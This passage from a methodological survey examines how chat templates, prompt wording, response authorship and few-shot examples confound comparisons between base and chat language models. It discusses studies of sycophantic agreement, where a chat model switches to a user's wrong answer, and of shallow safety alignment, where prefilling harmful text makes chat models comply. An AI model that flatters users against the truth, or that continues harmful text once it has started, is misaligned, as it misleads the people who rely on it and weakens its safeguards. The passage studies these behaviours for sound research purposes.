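The paper gives the missing template and the smaller dictionary as possible reasons for the lower number. The comparison can't separate their effects, and many of the chat-only latents in this type of crosscoder are false positives. A cleaner test would be to train two crosscoders of the same size and type on the same conversations, one with the template and one without.

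Template tokens can also make a method's results uninterpretable. Dumas and colleagues took a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model and looked for latents that became more active in the chat model, but they couldn't interpret the ones they found. They suggest that template tokens may have interfered, or that the dictionary may have been too small or undertrained, among other explanations. When a method gives uninterpretable results on templated text, a simple first step is to rerun it with the message and template positions separated.

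### Choosing a remedy

Masking is the right choice when the question concerns the message itself. To find out whether two models encode the Seattle sentence as false, a researcher can read both models' activations at the full stop and ignore everything after it. The opening tokens still need care because they come before the sentence and can affect its activations. A result of "no change" applies only to the message, not to how the chat model handles false statements in general.

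Reporting results separately for each group of positions discards no data, so a reader can still see what masking would have given. A templated conversation would have one result for the message, one for the closing part of the template and one for the response, ideally with special tokens reported apart from ordinary ones. This takes more space and more tests, and a researcher who looks at many positions will find some large difference by chance, so it helps to choose the positions before looking at the results. The base model is still unfamiliar with the markers, but separate reporting keeps that problem from affecting the other results.

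A plain-text dialogue format avoids the special tokens that are unfamiliar to a base model. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) used one such format for four chat models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma. The format opens with a sentence explaining that an instruction follows, then marks the instruction and the response with plain-text headings. The study compared chat models with each other, but the same format would suit a base model, which has learned every token in it.

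Plain text puts the chat model at a disadvantage, because it has learned to gather information at its own markers and may do so less at unfamiliar headings. A comparison in plain text could then find little change because the format failed to trigger the changed behaviour. One safeguard is to compare the chat model's answers in both formats first. If it refuses the same harmful requests and gives the same verdicts on the Seattle sentence and others like it, the plain format has probably preserved most of the relevant behaviour. If the answers differ, the activations probably do too.

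For Llama, Minder and colleagues kept the template's layout but replaced the troublesome markers with single ordinary tokens, so the number of positions stays the same. Both models can process the replacements, but neither has learned them as markers. Four hash signs stand for both the end of a header and the end of a turn, so only the surrounding text distinguishes the two. The chat model can probably distinguish them, but that is an assumption to check against its answers.

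Another option is to freeze all of the base model's weights except the markers' embeddings and train those briefly on conversations in the template. For three markers in Llama-3.1-8B, this would mean training 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 of the model's 8 billion parameters. The comparison could then use the chat model's real template, since both models would have trained embeddings for its markers.

The new embeddings could learn assistant behavior as well as the structure of a conversation. A few trained vectors at the right positions can greatly change a frozen model's behavior, so training them on an assistant's polite and careful answers could make the base model act like an assistant. The base model would then resemble the chat model because of the new embeddings, and the comparison would understate the effect of post-training. Conversations between people, with no assistant in them, are safer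 training text. Researchers can also test the trained markers on plain tasks before the main comparison. If the markers make the base model refuse harmful requests or answer questions in an assistant's style, they have learned more than the structure of a conversation.

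## Differences in wording and in the text that is run

The rest of the input can distort a comparison even when special tokens do not. Researchers may word a question differently for the two models. They may give both models identical text that is ordinary for one and unusual for the other, such as a dialogue with an assistant, which is much rarer in a base model's training data. They may also run both models on a response that only one of them would have generated.

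### The same string in a document and in a conversation

Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "I believe the answer is (B)" and ends with "I believe the answer is (". In a chat, the first sentence belongs to the user and the second to the assistant, so the chat model can name another letter without contradicting itself. In plain text, nothing marks the change of speaker, so the most likely author of both sentences is one person, who will probably name B again. Both models may answer B, but the chat model would be deferring to the user, while the base model would be predicting that the writer repeats the same answer.

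Removing the template from both prompts doesn't fully remove the confound. The chat model may still process a bare claim about Seattle as something a user wants checked, while the base model may continue it as a line from a quiz or a story. This difference comes from the weights, but it still confounds conclusions about truth because it reflects the kind of text each model predicts rather than whether the model represents the claim as false.

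### Sycophancy before and after chat tuning

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. They studied cases where a chat model can answer a question correctly but switches to a wrong answer that the user has stated, and asked whether post-training creates the mechanism behind the switch.

Their questions are four-choice science questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. One prompt contains only the question, and another adds the user's wrong opinion. The experiment patches attention heads, the separate units within each layer that move information between positions. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 in each layer and 1,024 in all. Chen and colleagues take one head's output at the last token of the plain run, insert it into the run with the opinion, and compute

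effect = (Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

where Δ is the model's score for the correct letter minus its score for the letter the user named. An effect of 0 means that the patch restores nothing, and 1 means that it fully restores the original preference.

In the chat model, some heads in layers 0 to 16 carry the user's opinion to the last position, and heads from layer 17 onwards retrieve the answer. To measure retrieval alone, Chen and colleagues also ran prompts that contained no opinion, and swapped the letters of the correct answer and a wrong one. The model should then change its letter only because the correct answer has moved.

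The researchers had to make two changes to the prompt for the base model. They used plain completions because it has no chat template, and they dropped "I believe" because they regard the convention about who "I" and "you" are as a product of post-training. The new prompt gives the question and choices and ends with "The answer is (". The version with an opinion inserts a sentence such as "The answer is (B)." just before that ending. The chat model got the same pronoun-free wording inside its chat template.

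| Base against chat model | Early heads (opinion) | Late heads (retrieval) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in both models' top ten | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects across heads | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope, chat effects on base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Mean effect of the ten strongest heads | 0.116 chat, 0.051 base | 0.118 and 0.117 |

For the early heads, the last row compares the ten strongest in the chat model with the same heads in the base model. Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training leaves answer retrieval essentially unchanged and amplifies the heads that carry an opinion, rather than creating the mechanism from scratch.

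### Which conclusions survive the template

The finding that both groups of heads already exist in the base model is reliable despite the difference in format. The early layers have 544 heads, so two random sets of ten would share 0.2 heads on average, but these two sets shared seven. A difference in format is much more likely to hide such an overlap than to create it.

The conclusion about retrieval is also fairly safe. To mask a real change, the template would have had to cancel the effect of tuning in one head after another and leave a correlation of 0.96. The main limit is that the comparison uses only questions that passed the screening in both models. Both had to answer correctly when given the question alone, follow the correct answer when its letter or text moved, and give way to a wrong opinion. This excludes questions on which tuning changed whether the model gives way.

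Amplification is harder to attribute. Picking the ten heads that are strongest in the chat model exaggerates the gap, because some of them will rank that high partly by luck. The slope and correlation avoid this problem. In an ordinary regression, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads, so the early effects are about 2.0 times as spread out in the chat model (1.33 / 0.68), while the ratio for the late heads is about 1.05. The opinion heads do have larger effects in the chat condition, but that condition combines tuned weights with a template.

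The template could matter because the base prompt, "The answer is (B). The answer is (", almost repeats itself, so a model can complete it by copying. In the chat prompt, template tokens separate the two sentences and assign them to different speakers. A head's effect is its share of the total shift towards the wrong letter, so copying by other heads in the base model would lower the opinion heads' share. Chen and colleagues showed that the opinion heads are not typical copying heads, and that mostly the same heads respond when the user describes the wrong answer without using its words. But they ran those tests on the chat model, and copying is a bigger concern in the base model.

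Their other experiments show that changing the prompt alone can substantially change the effects. When they kept the chat model's weights fixed and moved the opinion to a second round of conversation, early effects had a correlation of 0.73 with those in the original format, and eight of the top ten heads were the same. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the correlation fell to 0.27, and four of the top ten heads were the same. The correlation between base and chat was 0.68, close to the 0.73 from moving the opinion, so a change of format could account for much of the imperfect match.

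Running the chat model on the base model's plain completions would do much to explain the amplification. If the slope for early heads stayed near 1.33, the tuned weights would be responsible for it, at least on plain text. If the slope fell towards 1, the amplification would depend on the chat format.

### Repetition priming

A similar mismatch affects a larger claim in Ren and Wang's *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026). They tested repetition priming, the improvement in performance on a word that has already appeared in the context. Models classified nouns such as "tiger" as living or nonliving, and each noun appeared four times, with 1 to 15 other words between appearances. The score is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one.

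The score rose by 5.04 to 6.89 from the first to the fourth appearance in all seven base models. In the eight chat models, the change ranged from −4.14 to +3.80, and in most of them it got worse as more words separated the appearances. Ren and Wang describe this as a shift from automatic to controlled processing and associate it with post-training.

Ren and Wang ran only the chat models with chat templates. They repeated the test on the Llama 3 pair with three wordings of the instruction and answer cue. The effect of each extra intervening word stayed between −0.04 and +0.01 in the base model and between −0.32 and −0.27 in the chat model. This is good evidence that the wording doesn't cause the difference between the models. But all three versions used the template for the chat model only, so the check can't separate the effect of the template from that of the weights.

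The format may explain the difference. In plain text, the trials form a list of words and labels, so an obvious way to continue is to repeat the label that "tiger" had before. There is less reason to copy an old label in a conversation. In another test, Ren and Wang replaced the earlier answers with dots. The base models still gained 0.70 on average, while the chat models lost 2.36. Dots can pass for blanks in a document, but they are strange in place of answers in a chat, so the same edit may have disturbed the chat models more.

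Part of the base models' gain may not come from priming either. In a version with the labels A and B, the base Llama 3's score rose from 0.98 to 7.89 as words repeated. It then scored 4.02 on new words, even though Ren and Wang had just swapped the meanings of the labels. Much of the rise therefore doesn't depend on repeated words, probably because earlier trials serve as worked examples.

Switching off attention heads gives stronger evidence of a difference inside the models. Disabling the ten heads most associated with priming cut the base Llama 3's gain from 6.89 to 2.62, but the chat version's only from 2.05 to 1.97. Each drop is a causal result within one model. The difference between the drops could still partly come from the template, so it is better evidence that these models work differently in these formats than that post-training caused the difference.

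### Tasks and texts that suit one model

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied whether Qwen-3 models prepare for a word before producing it, for example by choosing "an" because "accountant" comes next. They were more careful about format in one respect, running chat models on both instructions and plain text in their main experiments because these models gave reasonable output on both.

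In an appendix, Hanna and Ameisen compared the chat models with their base versions. On sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", the base models with 1.7 billion parameters or more correctly chose "an" more often than their chat versions. On sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the chat models were much better at choosing "is". Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to the training data, because the first task resembles pretraining text and the second involves arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises. If they had run only one task, they would have reported either that tuning slightly harms this kind of planning or that it clearly improves it, depending on the task.

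On the second task, the chat models also got an instruction to repeat and complete the sentence, which Hanna and Ameisen removed for the base models. They found that removing it had little effect on the base models, but post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so the instruction could help a chat model more. Running the chat models without it would show how much of their advantage remains. The appendix compares only the models' answers, so it can't show whether the base models have the same internal planning features.

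The choice of text can affect the size of a measured change even when a study holds the wording fixed. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method for training models to reason about safety and measures the KL divergence between the tuned model and its base at each response token. It reports high divergence throughout the response on safety data but very low divergence on general data, which was the aim of the method. A researcher would therefore find a large change by running only safety text and a small one by running only general text.

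Mixing web text with dialogue doesn't remove the problem, because the average then depends on the proportions. Separate results for each kind of text are more useful. Reporting the average log-probability that each model assigns to the text also helps. A large gap suggests that the text is unusual for one of the models, although some of the gap can be the change under study.

### Who wrote the response

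Responses raise a further problem because somebody has to write them. An influential early result comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful requests. At each position k of a response y to a request x, they measured

KL(k) = KL divergence of chat(next token | x, y before k) from base(next token | x, y before k)

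The divergence was much higher over the first few response tokens than over later ones. They concluded that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins, which appears to strongly support the thin-wrapper claim.

Qi and colleagues got the harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safety training they had undone, so neither of the models being compared wrote them. At the first token, the chat model predicts a refusal but the text complies, so the two models' predictions differ sharply. Fifty tokens later, the text already contains much of the harmful answer, and both models predict that it will continue. The low divergence there is measured on text that the chat model would rarely produce by itself.

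Qi and colleagues wanted to know what happens once an answer has started badly, so this text was a sensible choice. In a separate test, the chat models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as they were given more tokens of a harmful answer. The result is misleading only if someone reads it as the total effect of post-training.

A standard identity makes the difference exact. In an appendix, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, prove that the KL divergence between two models' whole responses is a sum over positions:

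KL(chat responses from base responses) = Σ over k of the average of KL(k), with y written by the chat model

The identity holds only if the chat model wrote the text. For text from any other source, the sum still describes how the two models' predictions differ on that text, but it no longer measures how much their own responses differ.

If the chat model had written the responses, the peak would probably still have come early, but most of the responses would have been refusals. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests. The base model also tends to continue a refusal once it has begun. When Qi and colleagues started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Low divergence at later tokens would then mean that the base model continues a refusal much as the chat model does, whereas on a harmful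 answer it means that the chat model continues the harmful text much as the base model does.

Neither case shows that the later activations are alike. Two models can predict the same next word in a harmful answer even if only one still represents the request as something to refuse. Qi and colleagues measured predictions, so testing the thin-wrapper claim would also require probes or patching at those positions.

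*SafeSteer* (2026) shows that the tokens that seem to matter can depend on which model wrote the response. The method compares log-probabilities to find the tokens most relevant to safety, normally in responses from a steered version of the model. When the unsteered model wrote the responses instead, the method mostly selected line breaks, because the unsteered model did not continue refusing after the opening. Longer responses also helped, since they included the explanation for refusing as well as the opening phrase.

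### Early tokens and long averages

Response length affects an average over the response, just as message length affects an average that includes template tokens. Suppose the divergence is 2 at each of the first five tokens and 0.02 at every later token. The average is 1.01 over ten tokens but only 0.04 over 500. The Gemma replacement experiment with template tokens showed a similar but smaller gap between the early tokens and the full response.

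Averaging over many tokens can hide the few changes that determine what the model does. Meng and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They ran text from the trained models through both the base and trained models, then compared the predictions at each position using a symmetric variant of KL divergence that can't exceed 0.69. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions with one training method and more than 98% with another. But replacing a small fraction of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices progressively recovered the gain in performance.

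Measuring only the first tokens has the opposite problem. Qi and colleagues note that instruction tuning makes a model very confident in openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" on harmless requests. A base model that starts directly with the answer will differ greatly from the tuned model at the first token, even if the two answers have the same content. So a large early difference can come from a polite opening, a decision to refuse, or both.

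### Later tests of the early-token pattern

Later results support an early peak in divergence more than they support the claim that tuning changes little afterwards. In Meng and colleagues' data, divergence was highest near the start of the response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. Individual responses varied a lot, with high values scattered throughout. A version with supervised fine-tuning also diverged most near the start, but its divergence was elevated across the whole response. The study used mathematics problems rather than harmful requests, and its reinforcement learning did not aim to produce a chat assistant, so it tests how general the pattern is without repeating the original experiment.

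*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests why ordinary safety training mainly affects the start of a response. Once a response begins with a refusal, the base model already predicts the rest fairly well. Training then has little error to correct at later tokens, so most of the learning signal comes from the opening. The mathematical argument depends on an assumption about the base model's consistency, but it fits the effect of refusal prefixes in Qi and colleagues' tests.

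Different training examples change where a chat model diverges from its base model. Qi and colleagues further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples that start with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then turn to a refusal. This increased the divergence from the base model at later positions in harmful text. The concentration of divergence at early positions therefore results from how developers trained the models, and a researcher can't assume that a newer model has it.

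In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the trained models' difference from the base model starts at the first token and never fades. The trained models assess a request before committing to an answer, while the base model starts answering at once. The divergence between the aligned version and an unaligned version with the same structure spreads over the assessment, peaks around the decision and then gradually disappears. Much of the lasting gap from the base model thus reflects the layout of the response, which the two trained versions share. A researcher who compared the aligned version only with the base model could have mistaken the effect of that layout for a deep change in safety.

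A difference between the base and chat models may depend on which model wrote the answer, how the answer opens or what it says. To separate these possibilities, researchers can have each model answer the same requests, run both models on both sets of answers, and plot the difference by position for each set. For activations, the plots should also include a measure of the property being studied, such as a probe for harmful requests.

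## Getting the base model to do the task: few-shot prompting

Comparing two models on the same requests only works if both attempt the task. A chat model usually does, but a base model continues the text, and in ordinary documents a question is often followed by something other than its answer. After "Is the city of Seattle in France?", a base model may continue with "Is the city of Lyon in Italy?", as in a quiz sheet. Its activation at the first question mark then serves mainly to predict another question, while the chat model's activation at the end of its prompt serves to start an answer. Probing both models at the last token would therefore compare activations from two different tasks.

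The usual remedy is few-shot prompting, which places a few worked examples before the question so that an answer becomes the most likely continuation. But the examples also change the input, which can create or hide differences between the two models' activations.

### Failing to answer and failing to represent

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, report that a base model given a bare question may repeat it, make up new questions, add background, or answer in a way people find unhelpful. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, measured how often base models answer. They gave six models 500 mathematics questions and had another model judge whether each response answered the question, correctly or not, or only continued the text. Given only the question, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often of the six. The Llama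 and DeepSeek models all answered more often when the question was placed in a short text introducing a conversation between a user and an assistant. The weights were the same with and without this text, so at least some of the missing answers were a failure of elicitation.

A base model that fails to judge the Seattle sentence may have no representation of its falsity, or it may have one that it doesn't use in the current continuation. A probe at the sentence's full stop can reveal an unused representation. Laubrock's Apertus base model, for example, answered worse than chance despite a perfect probe score. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a linear classifier can miss information that the model stores in another form.

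A researcher can also measure directly whether a model is about to answer. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for a random whole number and computed the total probability that the model writes a number in the requested range and then stops. For numbers from 1 to 30, with two worked examples in the prompt, this was 0.995 for the base version of OLMo 2 7B but 0.341 for that of Gemma 3 1B. Ansari excluded models below 0.10 from the main comparisons because valid answers are only a small part of what those models write.

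Chat models can fail this check too. With its default template, Qwen3-0.6B puts a probability of 0.99965 on a marker that opens a block of reasoning. Its activation at that position prepares it to reason, so comparing that activation with one from a base model about to write a number would again compare two different tasks. Ansari closed the reasoning block in the template and started the chat models' answers with "Answer: ", so that both versions had to produce the number next.

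### What worked examples change

Few-shot examples can bring out an ability without reliably producing the format that an experiment needs. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), three examples with written reasoning raised the accuracy of the Gemma-2-9B base model by 20 to 54 percentage points, depending on the source of the questions. But the base model wrote the required numbered steps in at most 22% of its answers. The paper therefore treats its comparison with the chat version as confounded, because the experiment manipulates those steps and only the instruction-tuned model writes them reliably.

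The content of the examples can matter less than one would expect. Min and colleagues (2022) found that random labels did little harm on classification and multiple-choice tasks, so the examples seemed to work mostly by showing the format and the kind of input. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, repeated the test on open-ended requests, using two base models and three examples. GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 10:

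| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions with their correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Questions with answers to other questions of the same kind | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Questions with answers to questions of a different kind | 4.13 | 3.73 |

The answers alone produced nearly all of the gain, so the examples here worked mainly by showing what an answer looks like. Mismatched answers lowered performance much more than correct ones raised it. Carelessly chosen examples could therefore make a base model look less capable than it would with no examples.

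Examples also write information about the task into the activations. Todd and colleagues showed this with function vectors, which Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, describe and extend. For the task of naming a country's capital, the method has four steps:

1. Run the model on prompts with correct examples, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
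2. Run it on prompts where the examples have shuffled answers. Replace one head's output at a time with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct capital rises.
3. Take the 20 heads with the largest effects and add up their averages. The sum is the function vector.
4. Add this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers, in a prompt with no examples.

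If the model now names the capital, the vector encoded the task. Hendel and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar object, the task vector. In a comparison between models, the last token's activation therefore contains information about the particular country and also something like "name the capital", which comes from the examples.

Davidson and colleagues applied the method to short written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts with neither examples nor instructions. But instructions and examples worked mostly through different attention heads. Of the 20 heads listed for each, seven were shared in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B, with the same counts in the base and chat versions. The activations of a base model given examples and a chat model given an instruction would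 therefore differ at the last token even if post-training had changed nothing.

Post-training did change the relative depth of the heads. In base models, the heads that respond only to instructions were on average several layers deeper than those that respond only to examples, while in chat models the two were at almost the same depth. Davidson and colleagues also added the chat models' instruction vectors to the base models. This raised accuracy substantially in three base models but hardly at all in the Llama 3.2 ones. Where it worked, the base model could do the task once it had the task information, but was bad at getting that information from an instruction. The tasks were simple, so the same may not hold for longer ones.

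Examples and training can also affect different layers. *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) compares models on exam questions with no examples, with five examples and after fine-tuning. Five examples grouped the early layers' activations by subject, while fine-tuning grouped the later layers' activations by answer. If a researcher gave examples only to the base model, the examples would cause some of the difference in early layers, which the researcher could mistake for an effect of training.

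Another side effect is label bias. Take a prompt with four labelled statements, the number that Du and colleagues describe. If three of the four are true, the model may lean towards TRUE on the fifth. Suppose the examples add the same vector b to the activation for every statement. Then b cancels in a difference-in-means direction:

(mean over true + b) − (mean over false + b) = mean over true − mean over false

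The term b does not cancel in a probe with a fixed threshold. With examples in the prompt, a probe trained on bare statements could classify every statement as true, even though true and false statements are as far apart as before. If the researcher draws new examples for each statement, b also varies and adds noise. Balancing the example labels and varying their order reduces the problem. Ansari's example answers were 4 and 9, and neither was the number any base model gave most often in the ranges tested.

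Examples also lengthen the prompt. Lin and colleagues' standard prompt of three examples and some general instructions takes up 1,011 tokens, so the question starts about a thousand tokens later than it would on its own. Replacing the examples with unrelated text of the same length shows how much of their effect is due to length. Davidson and colleagues used a similar control for instructions, replacing them with natural text of about the same length and probability.

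### Examples for neither model, for one, or for both

Write p_0 for a prompt without examples and p_k for the same prompt with k examples. A researcher can then measure any of three differences:

examples for neither: h_chat(p_0) − h_base(p_0)

examples for the base model only: h_chat(p_0) − h_base(p_k)

examples for both: h_chat(p_k) − h_base(p_k)

Let E_base = h_base(p_k) − h_base(p_0) be the effect of the examples in the base model, and let E_chat be the same for the chat model. Giving examples only to the base model subtracts E_base from the chat-minus-base difference measured without examples. Giving them to both models adds E_chat − E_base, which leaves the difference unchanged only if the examples have the same effect in both models. That is unlikely when only one model can do the task without them.

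Leaving out few-shot examples can make post-training seem to have changed the model more than it did. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares how often the base and chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B use certain words in reply to introspective prompts. The base model produced gibberish in the chat template, so it was given a plain-text request to answer the question, without examples. "Philosophy" appeared in 34% of the chat model's responses and less than 9% of the base model's, and "experience" in 35% and 15%. Post-training may have made the model more likely to bring up philosophy, or the base model may have answered the question less often. The paper suggests using a few-shot prompt for a cleaner comparison.

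Lin and colleagues' safety scores show how far examples can move such a result. They ran Llama-2-7B on 200 harmful or provocative requests and had ChatGPT score the responses from 1 to 5:

| Llama-2-7B | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Base model, simple template, no examples | 1.57 |
| Base model, ordinary question-and-answer examples | 1.97 |
| Base model, general instructions and three assistant-style examples | 4.29 |
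| Base model, general instructions and eight assistant-style examples | 4.97 |
| Chat model | 5.00 |

Without examples, the gap is 3.43, which suggests that post-training created the safe behaviour. With eight assistant-style examples, the gap is 0.03, and post-training seems to have added almost nothing. However, one of the three assistant-style examples is a considerate reply to a question about torturing a friend, and the set of eight includes another safety example. The general instructions, which Lin and colleagues adapted from those for Llama 2's chat version, ask for harmless answers and mention refusing. Ordinary examples, which only get the base model to answer, raised the score by just 0.40, so most of the reduction in the gap came from a prompt that demonstrated the behaviour under study.

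If the base model's prompt includes an example of a refusal, a probe trained on activations to detect "this request calls for a refusal" may give the same score in both models. That would show that the base model can represent the property after a demonstration, but not that it does so when given the request alone.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) report results for two of the designs in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked models to choose between options with stated probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, and measured how far the distribution of answers was from those probabilities, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. In the main comparison, the base models got three examples, and the chat models got their chat template without examples. A further experiment used the base models' prompt for both kinds of model.

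| Distance from the target | Base model | Tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, examples for the base model only | 0.203 | 0.540 | 0.337 |
| Qwen2.5, examples for both | 0.198 | 0.459 | 0.261 |
| OLMo 2, examples for the base model only | 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| OLMo 2, examples for both | 0.236 | 0.317 | 0.081 |

The OLMo 2 rows use the version after supervised fine-tuning. Matching the prompts removed a little under a quarter of the difference for Qwen2.5 and almost none of it for OLMo 2. So Jang and colleagues' main conclusion, that tuned models are worse at this than their base models, doesn't depend on the mismatch. But the mismatch does change the size of the effect, by an amount that varies between models, so one can't apply the same correction to every model.

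Ansari's comparison also gives the base model two examples, with different answers, and the tuned model none. All 15 tuned models spread their choices less evenly than their base versions, and in one the share of probability on the wrong numbers rose from 0.135 to 0.966. The missing examples are unlikely to explain a change that large. For SmolLM2-1.7B the rise was only 0.115, and the examples might explain part of that by leading the base model to vary its answers.

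Giving both models the same examples removes the mismatch, but it can hide what post-training did. For example, a chat model that agrees with a user who claims that Seattle is in France may still label the claim FALSE after four correctly labelled statements, as the base model does, because both are now completing a pattern. Their last-token activations could be very similar on this prompt even if they are very different in an ordinary conversation. If this design finds no change, that finding applies to a task that chat models seldom do in practice.

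Examples do not always help the base model either. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), the score is the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in 20 attempts. Adding examples to the prompt changed it by these numbers of percentage points:

| Base model | School maths | Medical calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | +17.2 | −15.7 |
| SmolLM 3B | +6.8 | −17.1 |
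| Qwen3-0.6B | −3.3 | +9.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | −4.7 | +20.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | −1.5 | +9.0 |

In the paper's figures, each of the five models did better on one task and worse on the other when given examples, although the paper concludes that base models benefit from them. Researchers therefore have to measure, for each model and task, whether adding examples brings a base model closer to its full ability.

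### How far prompting reproduces a chat model

Lin and colleagues' URIAL, which prompts a base model with assistant-style examples, is the best-known attempt to turn a base model into an assistant by prompting alone. Vergara-Browne and colleagues list it among the evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis. If a fixed prompt could do everything that post-training does, that would strongly support the view that post-training changes the base model only superficially.

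Lin and colleagues started by comparing next-token predictions. They had a chat model answer 1,000 requests, then gave the base model the same preceding text at each position and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. For Llama-2-7B, that token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower mostly related to style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot".

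These figures are high partly because the chat model wrote the text. A partly written answer makes it clear from context that the text to predict is an answer, which a bare question leaves uncertain. As with Qi and colleagues' measurements, similar predictions don't show that the activations are similar.

Lin and colleagues then tested the prompt on the same kind of mixed requests. OpenAI's models rated the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as helpfulness and clarity, and the scores below are averages over the six. With URIAL, the base Mistral-7B scored 4.63, against 4.44 for its official chat version, and the base Llama-2-70B scored 4.74, against 4.67 for its chat version. The base Llama-2-7B with the prompt scored slightly lower than its chat version, at 4.33 against 4.47, but it had scored 2.90 without examples.

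Zhao and colleagues tested the method on more models and on MT-Bench, an established set of two-turn conversations with scores up to 10. The results were less favourable:

| Model | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B with URIAL | 7.61 | 6.61 |
| Llama-2-70B chat version | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with URIAL | 6.95 | 5.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B chat version | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 base model with URIAL | 7.96 | 5.04 |
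| GPT-4 chat version, March 2023 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

With the URIAL prompt, the base version of Llama-2-70B, one of the models in the original study, performed about as well as its chat version. Most of the other base models did worse than their chat versions, and the gap was much wider in the second turn. This is partly because each of URIAL's examples contains only one turn. Adding a second turn to the examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below its chat version's. Adding more high-quality examples also helped, but the improvement levelled off after 10 to 30 examples.

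Zhao and colleagues also found that much of URIAL's success came from the settings for choosing tokens. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalized repetition. With those settings, the Mistral-7B-v0.2 base model scored 6.61 with no examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. The settings take effect after the model has computed its activations on the prompt, so changing them can turn useless text into a reasonable answer without changing the last-token activation on the prompt. Researchers who use good answers as evidence that an activation belongs to the right task should keep these settings fixed.

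Zhao and colleagues also used the same 3 to 4,000 examples either as a prompt or as training data. With high-quality examples, the two methods scored almost the same on the first turn, but fine-tuning was clearly better on the second. These results are strong evidence against the claim that a prompt reproduces a chat model in general, but they are consistent with the more modest claim that base models already have much of what a single good answer needs. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the usual difference between base and chat models lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, but argues that training for reasoning may be less superficial.

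A thousand-token prompt can change the activations at every later position, just as new weights can. If prompting and tuning lead to the same answer, they may do so through the same internal changes or different ones.

### Refusal rates under different prompts

Base models also refuse some harmful requests, although researchers often treated refusal as something that models learn only in post-training. A small experiment in 2024 gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions, and counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models 90%.

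The experimenters adapted the prompt to each base model. The base Qwen 1.5 0.5B could handle its chat version's template, so both versions got the same one. Given its chat version's template, the base Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense, so the experimenters switched to a slightly different layout that called the second speaker "assistant". For LLaMA 1 7B, they left out the introductory text that its chat version normally gets, because the base model might have picked up the behaviour from it.

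A later test by one of the experimenters shows that this precaution was sensible. Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the user and the assistant. It refused 100% when the prompt began by describing an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", though the description doesn't mention refusing. Adding those few words raised the refusal rate by 87 percentage points, about twice the 42-point gap between the average base and chat models.

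Counting refusal phrases also doesn't distinguish between kinds of refusal. A number of Pythia's and LLaMA 1's refusals were of the form "I'm sorry, I don't understand", which is a common phrase on the internet and may have nothing to do with harm. Two models could refuse equally often even if one represents the danger of the request and the other represents only the likely reply of a confused assistant. A base model's refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt and reading the responses.

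### Base models that have already seen chat data

The rates may also be high because the base models had already been trained on conversations with assistants. Developers now include such material in pretraining on purpose. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba pretrained its Qwen2 models partly on "high-quality multi-task instruction data", meant to improve instruction following, and on text generated by earlier Qwen models. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports that Qwen2's chat models were used to filter the pretraining data and generate some of it.

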